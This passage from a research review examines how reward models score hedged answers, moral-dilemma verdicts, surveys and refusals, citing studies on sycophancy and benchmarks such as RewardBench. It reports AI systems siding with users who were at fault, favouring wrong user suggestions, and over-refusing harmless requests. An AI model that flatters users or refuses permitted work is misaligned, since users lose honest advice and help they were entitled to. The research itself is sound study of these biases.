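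| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, before | Same, after correction | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
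| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The bias against doubt therefore persists in newer models. The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, lost the least accuracy, partly because its accuracy was close to chance to begin with. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time.

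Before the correction, the preference for direct answers was almost as strong on questions that the reward model could not answer as on those it could. The preference would be reasonable if it faded on the questions the model could not answer. On the academic questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct right answer above the hedged one in 99.7 per cent of cases when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and in 98.6 per cent when it had ranked them wrongly.

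Some of the penalty may be for length rather than doubt. The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, and Fein's team found that several of the newer models score long-winded maths solutions lower than concise ones. The hedging test did not control for length.

### Removing the "hedging" direction

The correction changes the reward model's internal state just before the output layer turns it into a score. That state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The method has three steps.

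1. The researchers run hedged and direct versions of many answers through the reward model and record the final state for each.
2. They subtract the average direct state from the average hedged state and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, along which hedging moves the state.
3. For every new answer with state h, they remove the part of h that lies along p: corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

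In an invented example, hedging moves the state by 2 units along p and the output layer subtracts 0.8 points for each unit, so hedging lowers the score by 1.6 points. After the correction, every answer has a value of zero along p, so this penalty disappears, while differences in other directions still affect the score.

The correction almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy on hedged right answers. It also made the preference for direct answers depend more on whether the reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly. For the Llama-based Skywork model on academic questions, the rate at which the direct right answer beat the hedged one fell from 99.7 to 65.4 per cent where the model had ranked the plain answers correctly, and from 98.6 to 33.7 per cent where it had not. Fein and colleagues report this pattern for every model, but it didn't hold in every collection. On the maths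 questions, two Skywork models still favoured the direct answer, slightly or clearly, when they had ranked the answers wrongly.

The correction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1 per cent. In the 257 cases there where it changed which answer scored higher, GPT-5.1 rated the answer that now scored higher as more uncertain, at 3.29 against 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 10. The correction therefore affected ordinary answers as well as the template it was built from, though the shift was small.

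As a side effect, it also shrank one Skywork model's average margin between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, but the odds formula for the trained policy does, so the scores would have much less influence if a developer kept the same training settings.

A related experiment shows that such a direction can carry useful information. The team attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers, noted which label each reward model scored highest, and correlated that label with whether the model had picked the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one. Part of the Llama-based model's preference for confident labels had tracked correctness, and fully removing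 the directions removed that part too.

### Why doubt about a dilemma is different

All of these tests have an answer key that shows whether the doubt was warranted, but the sister's dilemma has none. A hedge there could mean at least two things. "A lot depends on whether she would want to know" means that a fact is missing, which the sibling might be able to find out. "I'm not certain that honesty matters more here" means that the reasons themselves conflict, and learning more about the sister may not settle that. A reward model that penalised the second kind of hedge might be penalising an accurate description of the problem.

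Fein's ordering does not apply directly either, because it depends on which verdict is correct. One way to adapt it is to suppose that each camp treats its own verdict as correct. People who favour telling would then rank the four answers, from best to worst, as "tell", hedged "tell", hedged "do not tell" and "do not tell", and their opponents would rank them in reverse. If the public splits evenly, every comparison among the four answers also splits evenly, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and hedging does not lower an answer's score.

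If 60 per cent favour telling, each answer in the list beats every later one by 60 to 40. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores are as follows.

| Answer | Best score | Effect of doubt on this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" | 0.31 | |
| "Tell her", hedged | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| "Do not tell her", hedged | −0.10 | +0.2 |
| "Do not tell her" | −0.31 | |

Doubt should lower the score of the majority's verdict by about 0.2 points and raise the minority's by about the same amount. A reward model that penalized doubt in both verdicts, as the five models did for both right and wrong answers, would fit these votes badly. The example assumes that people judge doubt only by whether it weakens their own side. Real annotators might value modesty in a moral adviser, or find it irritating, whichever verdict they hold.

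There is some evidence that reward models score hedged answers higher. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets of human or machine preferences. The preferred answers used more indirect language than the rejected ones, the opposite of what the factual tests would suggest. However, the paper's definition of indirect language includes politely offering suggestions instead of instructions as well as hedging, so "Here are some things that might help" would count even if the writer had no doubts. The preferred answers could also have been better in other ways that happened to go with a gentler tone.

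The Llama-based Skywork model also appears to reward openness. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unknown biases by having language models propose features of high-scoring answers, then rewrite answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible. On questions about political opinions, one feature that passed their validation round was a sentence saying what would change the writer's view. Adding it tended to raise the reward model's score, while an LLM judge preferred the answers without it. Admitting that one could be persuaded is different from saying "I'm not sure", but the result suggests that the exact form of doubt matters, so a correction built from a single phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" might miss other forms.

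The search also covered requests for opinions on moral dilemmas, such as whether a parent may secretly track a teenager's phone. None of the 17 biases on the final list came from that topic. This is only weak evidence that the reward model treats moral answers fairly, because the list included only features that the reward model favoured and the judge marked down. If both favoured confident verdicts, the search would have missed that preference. The rewriting method would suit this question well, because a researcher could add doubt to each verdict on a dilemma, remove it again, and compare the scores.

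### A policy that judged its own moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, comes closer to contested dilemmas, although an LLM judge supplied the reward. The team extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidates passed. The team paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 training prompts.

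For each prompt, a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model then acted as judge and compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgments. If its choice changed when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so the team used an extension of it:

P(argument i beats argument j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + ν exp(s_j)), with ν greater than 1

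Here s is an argument's strength, and ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1 the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At ν = 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The team subtracted a penalty for length, then trained the model towards arguments that scored above the average of the other seven.

The team also checked the judge against people, using 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. When the judge chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 55.0 per cent on pairs with nearly equal ratings to 93.3 per cent on pairs with very different ones. The judge also changed its choice with the order more often on the close pairs, 35.1 per cent of the time compared with 22.7 per cent on the very different ones. Scoring those reversals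 as ties therefore gave close pairs somewhat weaker rewards. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4 per cent, but it left 10.7 per cent of all pairs undecided, compared with 33.5 per cent for the small judge.

Training made the policy's own verdicts more consistent, but it also made the judge less consistent, because the two shared weights. After training, the judge left 47.3 per cent of pairs undecided, although its accuracy on the pairs it could decide both before and after stayed the same.

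Of the linguistic features the team tracked, "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with reward. Their use grew by about one standard deviation between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for longer answers. Words that concede a point, such as "although" and "even if", became rarer. The table shows how the trained policy then did on other tests.

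| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Verdict reverses when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Scenario recognised as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Siding with the narrator in both tellings of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive and steadier but did no better on the tests of judgment. The loss on the fables is small but statistically clear. The model itself scored the indirectness and framing results, and a separate 31-billion-parameter judge produced very different levels. That judge classed 11.2 per cent of the original replies as indirect and 0.6 per cent of the later ones, while its figure for acceptance of the user's framing rose from 54.3 to 58.6 per cent. Both judges' scores moved in the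 same direction on each measure.

"Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five frameworks, falling only in Kantian arguments. On MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, the trained policy recognised the ambiguity slightly more often than before. This suggests that the reward did not simply suppress doubt. The policy seems to have moved towards stating firmly what someone should do while still mentioning what might go wrong.

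The instructions probably explain part of the shift too. The prompt required the model to resolve each dilemma using only one framework and to recommend a clear course of action. People often doubt whether honesty outweighs kindness because they see the force of several frameworks at once, but the task allowed only one. The judge compared the quality of arguments under 15 headings, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. None of the headings covered whether the writer's confidence was justified. A human annotator choosing between two replies to the sibling would be answering a different question, and might well prefer the less forceful argument.

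The study trained each version of the policy only once, but it shows that rewarding good arguments can make moral advice more categorical. No one has measured how far apart an ordinary reward model would score a plain "tell her" and a hedged one.

### Verdicts that agree with the user

People who ask for moral advice often reveal which answer they hope for. If the sibling writes "I'm inclined to keep quiet. Should I tell her?", a reward model might score "do not tell her" higher because that answer agrees with the user, regardless of what the model has learned about honesty.

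Language models clearly tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues gave eight of them 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment had found the writer at fault. In one, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. The top comment is a rough standard, particularly for divisive posts, but a model without a bias towards the user would be unlikely to err so often in the user's favour.

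It is harder to establish whether human preferences reward this. In the same team's sample of advice requests, preferred answers contained more emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. An answer can also validate the sibling's feelings while giving an unwelcome verdict, as in "It's natural to dread this conversation, but you should tell her." The finding therefore fits a preference for kindness at least as well as a preference for agreement.

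The direct evidence on reward models again comes from factual questions. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The rate was highest for the OpenAssistant model, but it was still 58 per cent for the much newer AllenAI model.

Removing a direction in the model's internal state worked for hedging but did not work well for agreement with the user. In the AllenAI model, on maths questions, it raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 per cent and cut agreement with helpful ones from 96 to 28 per cent. Fein's team concludes that agreement with the user is mixed with signals that the reward model needs. The same seems likely for moral advice, since a good reply has to take seriously what the sibling says about the family.

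A reward model that favours agreement is not necessarily the main reason chatbots agree with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) followed three openly documented language models through their training, using two tests of sycophancy. One measured how often a model endorsed the opinion of a user who had described their views on politics, philosophy or language research. The other averaged several of the measures Cheng's team developed, including validation and indirectness. Higher figures mean more sycophancy.

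| Model and test | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, user's opinion | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| OLMo 3, user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Tülu 3, user's opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| SmolLM3, advice | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3, advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3, advice | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

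Most of the rise came before the models saw any preference data. When the results include a third test, which measures whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers contributed more to the rise than people's preferences did.

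The evidence is strong for these three models, but it does not rule out a real effect of preferences. When a percentage is already near 100, a small rise can mean a large change in odds. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent doubled its odds of endorsing the user's opinion, which corresponds to a βd of about 0.7 in favour of agreement in the formula for the ideal policy. The three models learned directly from preference pairs, by DPO or a similar method, so the study did not examine the scores of a separate reward model. And if both answers in a training pair already agreed with the user, the model could not learn from that pair to agree more or less.

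Agreement is also less clearly a fault when the dilemma is contested. The sibling knows the sister, and "I'm inclined to keep quiet" may reflect years of experience that the prompt doesn't mention. An adviser could reasonably give that some weight. But the sibling may just want to avoid an unpleasant conversation, and the sister's interests don't depend on which answer the sibling hopes to hear. A reward model that adds the same bonus for agreement in every case doesn't distinguish between these situations.

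Researchers could measure the bonus for agreeing with the user in the same way as the bonus for agreeing with the question, using one prompt in which the sibling leans towards telling and one in which the sibling leans towards silence. In an invented case, the margins for "tell her" might be +0.9 and −0.3. The lean towards telling would be their average, 0.3, and the bonus for agreeing with the user would be half their difference, 0.6. Because the bonus is larger than the lean, the user's hint would decide which verdict scored higher.

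Adding hedged versions of both verdicts would show whether the penalty for doubt depends on what the user wants to hear. Doubt can soften bad news, so a reward model might score "You should probably tell her, though I'm not certain" above the plain verdict when the sibling hopes to stay silent, and below it when the sibling hopes to tell her. The average over both prompts could then show no penalty, even though doubt changed the score under each. Testing a single dilemma would take only four answers under two prompts, but none of these studies included that comparison.

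## Answers that give no verdict

A balanced survey and a flat refusal both leave the sibling without a verdict, but the survey gives the sibling reasons to weigh, while the refusal only suggests asking someone else. A reward model could score the survey above "tell her" and the refusal far below it, so evidence about how reward models score refusals is a poor guide to how they score surveys.

### Forms of abstention

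*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on abstention, which it defines as a language model's refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum and lists five ways of expressing it. For each way, the table adds an invented reply to the sibling.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Inability | "I can't help with private family matters." |
| Rejecting the question | "You're assuming that one choice is right, and I don't think either is." |
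| Several perspectives without a preference | "Honesty speaks for telling her, and the harm to the marriage speaks against it." |
| Cautious disclaimer | "News like this can end a marriage, and I'm not a counsellor. If you do talk to her, do it in private." |
| Lack of knowledge or certainty | "I don't know your sister well enough to say." |

The list doesn't include clarifying questions, although Wen and colleagues think a model should abstain when a query is ambiguous or incomplete. An answer can also combine a disclaimer with a verdict, as in "This could end her marriage, but you should tell her." Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention.

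Reward models probably learn to score flat refusals and surveys of considerations from different kinds of training pairs. Flat refusals appear mostly in safety data, where they are ranked above answers to dangerous requests, and in ordinary chat, where they are ranked below useful answers. The sibling's question is harmless, so a reward model is likely to give the refusal a low score. The survey may score well because it resembles the long, relevant answers that annotators tend to like. Neither score may have anything to do with moral balance. A researcher could test this by comparing the survey's score with that of an equally long answer that mentions the same considerations and then gives a verdict.

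### Benchmarks that decide in advance when to decline

A benchmark that measures accuracy needs a designated winner for each prompt, so its developers have to decide when a refusal should win. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe how they did this for RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The benchmark's safety section has 740 response pairs, and a refusal wins in 490 of them. In the other 250, the request is harmless but contains an alarming word, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and the helpful answer wins. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would be right on 66 per cent of the pairs, and only the harmless requests would reveal this bias.

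The table shows how often three models scored the designated answer higher.

| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

ArmoRM mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The Qwen model, a policy scored through its implicit reward, often favoured refusals for both, while UltraRM tended to favour compliance. Lambert and colleagues link UltraRM's tendency to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

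The sibling's question would belong with the harmless requests, where a refusal counts as a mistake. But the survey and the two verdicts all respond to the question, so labeling it harmless would not determine which of them should score highest.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25 per cent on them. The 450 safety prompts come from a dataset of requests that a chatbot should decline fully or in part. For each, the team set one answer that declines against three that comply, and checked every item by hand. Because the declining answer is always right, a reward model that always preferred declining would do very well.

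Another section, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It gets more if the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. Suppose red scores 5.0, green 4.6 and brown, the wrong answer, 3.0. Green scores 1.6 above brown and the correct answers are only 0.4 apart, so the model gets full credit. If red scored 8.0, the correct answers would be 3.4 apart and the model would lose the extra credit.

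Among the 21 leading models in the paper's results, safety scores ranged from 88.1 to 96.9 and Ties scores from 67.2 to 90.6. The overall leader, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.7 on safety and 81.2 on Ties.

High safety scores depend partly on the training data. Malik and colleagues used two preference datasets to train reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With every base model, the Skywork dataset produced a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than the Tülu dataset did. The scores may also be fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, used the RewardBench 2 safety prompts and found high risks in nearly all the models it examined.

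None of this covers contested moral questions, because Malik and colleagues deliberately left out categories on which people disagree about what a chatbot should do, including subjective matters, underspecified queries and requests that treat the chatbot as human. The sister's dilemma would probably count as a subjective matter, and a clarifying question is a natural reply to an underspecified query. The exclusion makes sense for a benchmark that needs right answers, but it means that a safety score of 97 is no evidence about whether a reward model would favour a verdict, a survey or a refusal on a contested moral question.

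A researcher could adapt the Ties test by treating both verdicts as correct and an irrelevant reply as wrong. They would still have to decide whether an answer that surveys the positions without giving a verdict counts as correct, which is the point in dispute. Some papers that use the benchmark skip Ties, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which dropped it as unsuited to its evaluation setting.

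### "Unknown" against two committed answers

Elle tested the seven reward models on questions from BBQ, a dataset about social stereotypes, that include declining to choose as an option. In one, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bomb explodes, and the question is who probably planted it. The possible answers are the Muslim, the Christian and "unknown", which is correct. A second version adds that the Christian man confessed, so the correct answer is "the Christian". Elle counted the highest-scoring answer as the reward model's choice.

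Two Pythia-based models leaned towards "unknown", seemingly even in many cases where the context identified the culprit. Beaver never chose "unknown". UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender matched the designated answers best, so they tended to choose "unknown" when the context left the question open and to name a person otherwise.

Beaver readily committed to a verdict, but where the context settled the question, it chose the right one of the two people only 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

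Forms of abstention, such as refusing and admitting ignorance, need separate tests because a reward model can score one low and another high. UltraRM scored refusals below harmful answers for about four fifths of RewardBench's dangerous and offensive requests, but it was among the best models at choosing "unknown" when the facts were missing.

In BBQ, "unknown" means that a fact is missing, and a confession can supply it. There may be no single fact that settles whether honesty outweighs kindness, but some facts would make the sister's dilemma easier. Adding "She has always said she would want to know" to the prompt should raise the score of "tell her" relative to the survey that gives no verdict. If the gap between the two scores stayed the same, the reward model would be rewarding the survey's form regardless of the case.

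The opinion surveys can't fill this gap because Elle dropped the refusal option from them. Their results don't show whether reward models would have scored declining to answer above every opinion.

### When people disagree about refusing

Zhang and colleagues found that some of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators involved refusals. In 5 per cent of the divisive pairs they read, one answer complied and the other refused, as with a prompt asking for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. In another 20 per cent, both answers refused in some way. For example, when a user asked why Latinos are privileged, both replies challenged the question in different words.

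Since 39 per cent of all MultiPref pairs diverged, these figures correspond to roughly 2 and 8 per cent of the dataset. The dataset may contain more pairs in which both answers were refusals, so the figures don't show that people care more about how a chatbot refuses than about whether it does.

The team then examined how an LLM judge handled diverging pairs whose prompts came from a dataset about harmful requests. The first row of the table compares compliant answers with refusals. The other rows each compare refusals with and without a particular feature.

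| Feature of the answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refuses and encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refuses and prescribes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Refuses and criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refuses and clearly states complete inability to comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The refusal to the sibling combines two of these features. "I can't advise on private family matters" states an inability, and "A counsellor may be able to help" encourages professional help, so one feature would count in the refusal's favour with this judge and the other against it. However, the figures do not isolate the effect of each feature. Refusals that suggest a solution are probably also longer and more useful in other ways.

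Clarifying questions also scored lower. On underspecified prompts, an LLM judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several possible answers and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. In the sister's dilemma, a reply that surveys the possible answers might similarly outscore "Has she ever said whether she would want to know?" The question could lead to better advice once the user answers it, but a judge that sees only one reply can't give credit for that. A trained reward model might score these replies differently, but it has the same limitation if it scores one reply at a time.

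Zhang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks unfairly punish chatbots that follow a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe. They propose removing the prompts that divide people. They tried their method for finding them on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests:

1. They took the replies of the five language models that ranked highest on the benchmark.
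2. They ran their classification reward model on each reply to predict the spread of its ratings.
3. They multiplied the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. A reply with a 30 per cent chance of each gets 0.09, while one with a 2 per cent chance of a 1 and a 60 per cent chance of a 5 gets 0.012.
4. They averaged the five results for each prompt and ranked the prompts.

The team read the 50 prompts at the top of the ranking. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. Another 8 were underspecified. In 6 of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost in 5 of the 6.

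This method could miss moral dilemmas. If all five chatbots gave the sibling a balanced overview that nearly everyone would rate 3 or 4, the products would be close to zero and the dilemma would look uncontroversial. Removing the prompts it does find would make the benchmark fairer but leave contested questions untested, as in RewardBench 2.

### What forced choices hide

A single annotator can also be torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges by several priorities, each with its own authority. In one example, a rule for automated decisions can save either the person's mother or 1,000 other people. The priority on family favours the mother, the priority on numbers favours the 1,000, and the person may have no settled answer. Flanigan and Si call this state conflict and distinguish it from indifference, where no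 priority favours either option, as in a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A forced choice records both states as an ordinary preference.

A score margin of zero could reflect either conflict or indifference, just as it could reflect either a divided public or two equally good answers. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry is a special case of their model in which conflict and indifference have no effect on behaviour beyond random noise.

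The data depend on how torn annotators choose. If they choose at random, their votes will split evenly. If they always choose the more honest answer, "tell her" will look strongly preferred, and a reward model will learn to score it much higher than the alternative. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, such habits made the learned preferences much less accurate by some measures and slightly less accurate by others. Letting the simulated people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when their reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference. The simulations used one person at a time and simple lists of features, so the benefit for long written answers is uncertain.

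Some priorities cannot show up in a single comparison. For example, a person might want a chatbot to give the same advice about an unfaithful wife as about an unfaithful husband. That person could vote for either verdict on the sister, so their vote would not show whether they hold this priority.

A reward model can learn about non-verdict answers even when annotators must choose between two answers, as long as one of the two is a survey of the competing views. In an invented case, 45 per cent of annotators favour telling the sister, 45 per cent favour silence and 10 per cent are torn. The torn annotators like the survey best, and everyone else ranks it between the two verdicts.

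| Comparison | Votes | Best margin for the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" against "do not tell her" (torn annotators choose at random) | 50/50 | 0 |
| Survey against "tell her" | 55/45 | 0.20 |
| Survey against "do not tell her" | 55/45 | 0.20 |

If annotators see only the two verdicts, their votes look the same as if nobody were torn. If they also see the survey, it scores highest, although 90 per cent of them would rather have a verdict. At β = 10, the margin of 0.20 would multiply the policy's odds of giving the survey instead of either verdict by about 7.

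The result reverses if everyone who wants a verdict would rather read the opposite verdict than a survey. The survey then gets only 10 per cent of the vote in each comparison and scores 2.2 points below both verdicts, even though just as many people are torn. Wen and colleagues suggest training on rankings of answers that abstain to different degrees, instead of on pairs. Full rankings of the sister's five answers would at least show whether people liked the survey best or only tolerated it.

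### Should a reward model favour balance?

Wen and colleagues argue that a chatbot should abstain when someone asks for its personal opinions or values, because the asker is treating the model as a person. On that view, the survey should score higher than either verdict. But the argument fits "What would you do?" better than "Should I tell her?", because the sibling is asking for advice, and a chatbot can compare reasons without claiming to have a family or a conscience.

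Zhang and colleagues worry about policies that serve a single viewpoint, which is a different reason for caution about verdicts. An answer that surveys the positions would avoid this problem by including the reasons that matter to each side. But consistently refusing or asking for clarification would also avoid it, and they consider that legitimate too, so their argument supports pluralism more than balance in particular.

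One objection to rewarding answers that give no verdict is that they can be unhelpful. Lambert and colleagues count refusing a harmless request as an error, and Wen and colleagues themselves warn that chatbots may abstain too often if reward models overemphasise safety or the preference data favour abstention. Another objection is that such answers can be evasive. Cheng and colleagues include indirect advice in their measures of sycophancy, which fits the complaint that a chatbot may survey the options to avoid giving unwelcome advice.

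A balanced answer can also mislead. If the affair were still going on and the husband had exposed the sister to an infection, the reasons for telling her would be much stronger, and an answer that gave both sides equal space would misrepresent them. A reward model that favoured balance on every moral question would still reward that answer. The bonus for balance should therefore depend on how evenly matched the reasons are, but single-score reward models have so far been poor at detecting even how divided people are.

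These objections are strongest against a survey that only lists reasons. A better survey might add, "If she has told you she would want to know, that counts heavily in favour of telling her." This would help the sibling decide while still giving no verdict.

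## Where reward models disagree with one another

One reward model might score the plain "tell her" highest while another scores the balanced survey highest, so the advice the sibling gets could depend on which model the developer used. The closest evidence on how often reward models differ comes from one-word answers and general chat. Any comparison also requires a measure that works for models with very different scoring scales.

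### Comparing margins on different scales

Suppose three reward models, X, Y and Z, each score two opposing verdicts on each of four dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with kindness. The table gives each model's margin for the honest verdict.

| Dilemma | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +5 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two models score the same verdict higher, which happens when their margins have the same sign. X agrees with Y on three dilemmas and with Z on three, while Y and Z agree on only two.

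Two models can have high raw agreement by chance. If each favoured honesty in 90 per cent of dilemmas, for unrelated reasons, they would agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, calculated as it is for annotators, corrects for chance and would be zero in this case. The correction often matters in practice. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared ratings of text by people and language models. The highest raw agreement between people and a model was 79 per cent, but kappa between people and models never exceeded 0.44.

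Rank correlation uses more of the information. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Four dilemmas make six pairs. Models X and Y order five of them the same way and differ only on dilemmas 3 and 4, so their tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

| Models | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau |
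|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| X and Z | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Y and Z | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

A high tau with a low kappa would mean that two models rank the dilemmas similarly but switch from favoring kindness to favoring honesty at different points in the ranking. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models graded answers, with rank correlation exceeding kappa whenever one grader in the pair was lenient. Both measures require a positive margin to have the same meaning for every dilemma and model, here that the honest verdict scored higher.

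The variance of the raw margins would be a poor substitute because it follows the size of X's margins. Across the three models, it is 21.8, 2.1, 7.5 and 0.2 for the four dilemmas. If Z's margin on dilemma 1 were +0.5 instead of −0.5, all three models would favour honesty there, but the variance would only fall from 21.8 to 19.0.

Dividing each model's margins by their average size removes most of this problem. The variances become 2.2 and 0.8 on the disputed dilemmas (1 and 3) and 0.3 on each of the other two. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how chatbots should refuse requests, put five reward models on a common scale by converting each model's scores to z-scores (subtracting the model's average and dividing by its standard deviation). Subtracting the average from the scores doesn't change which answer a model prefers, because the average cancels out of every margin. Subtracting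 the average margin from the margins themselves could erase a real lean. X's margins average +2.75, so the subtraction would turn its +1 on dilemma 4 into −1.75 and reverse its preference.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

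The models scored on very different scales, with a variance of 12 for one Skywork model and less than 0.001 for ArmoRM. Their highest-scoring words also differed. Of two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because such words appear often in the rejected answers in safety data.

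To compare the models with people, the team used 1.8 million choices that about 12,500 visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average tau was 0.55 between two reward models' rankings of these items and 0.29 between a reward model's ranking and the visitors'. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, and a reward model and the visitors would do so about 65 per cent of the time. The reward models' rankings were therefore more similar to one another than to the visitors'. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the items.

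The rankings also depended on the question's framing. When the team asked for the worst thing ever, the order did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly under both questions, and a few scored well under both, including the non-committal "depends" and the refusal "impossible". The team also searched for longer high-scoring answers, using only the small Gemma-based model. Replies stressing that the question was subjective did well there too, particularly when it was about the worst thing. A balanced survey of the sister's dilemma might score higher because of a similar tendency, though the replies in this search were mostly ungrammatical strings.

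The team compared all 45 pairs of the ten reward models to test whether pairs with the same base model had more similar rankings. According to their later paper, the base model alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in rank differences. But when the regression also included how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, the base model's effect nearly disappeared. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models all used Gemma. Separating them would require an experiment in which only the base model changes.

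### Agency, communion and the base model

Christian and colleagues ran that experiment in their 2026 paper, after identifying the difference with a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals and abilities, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Ten leading reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

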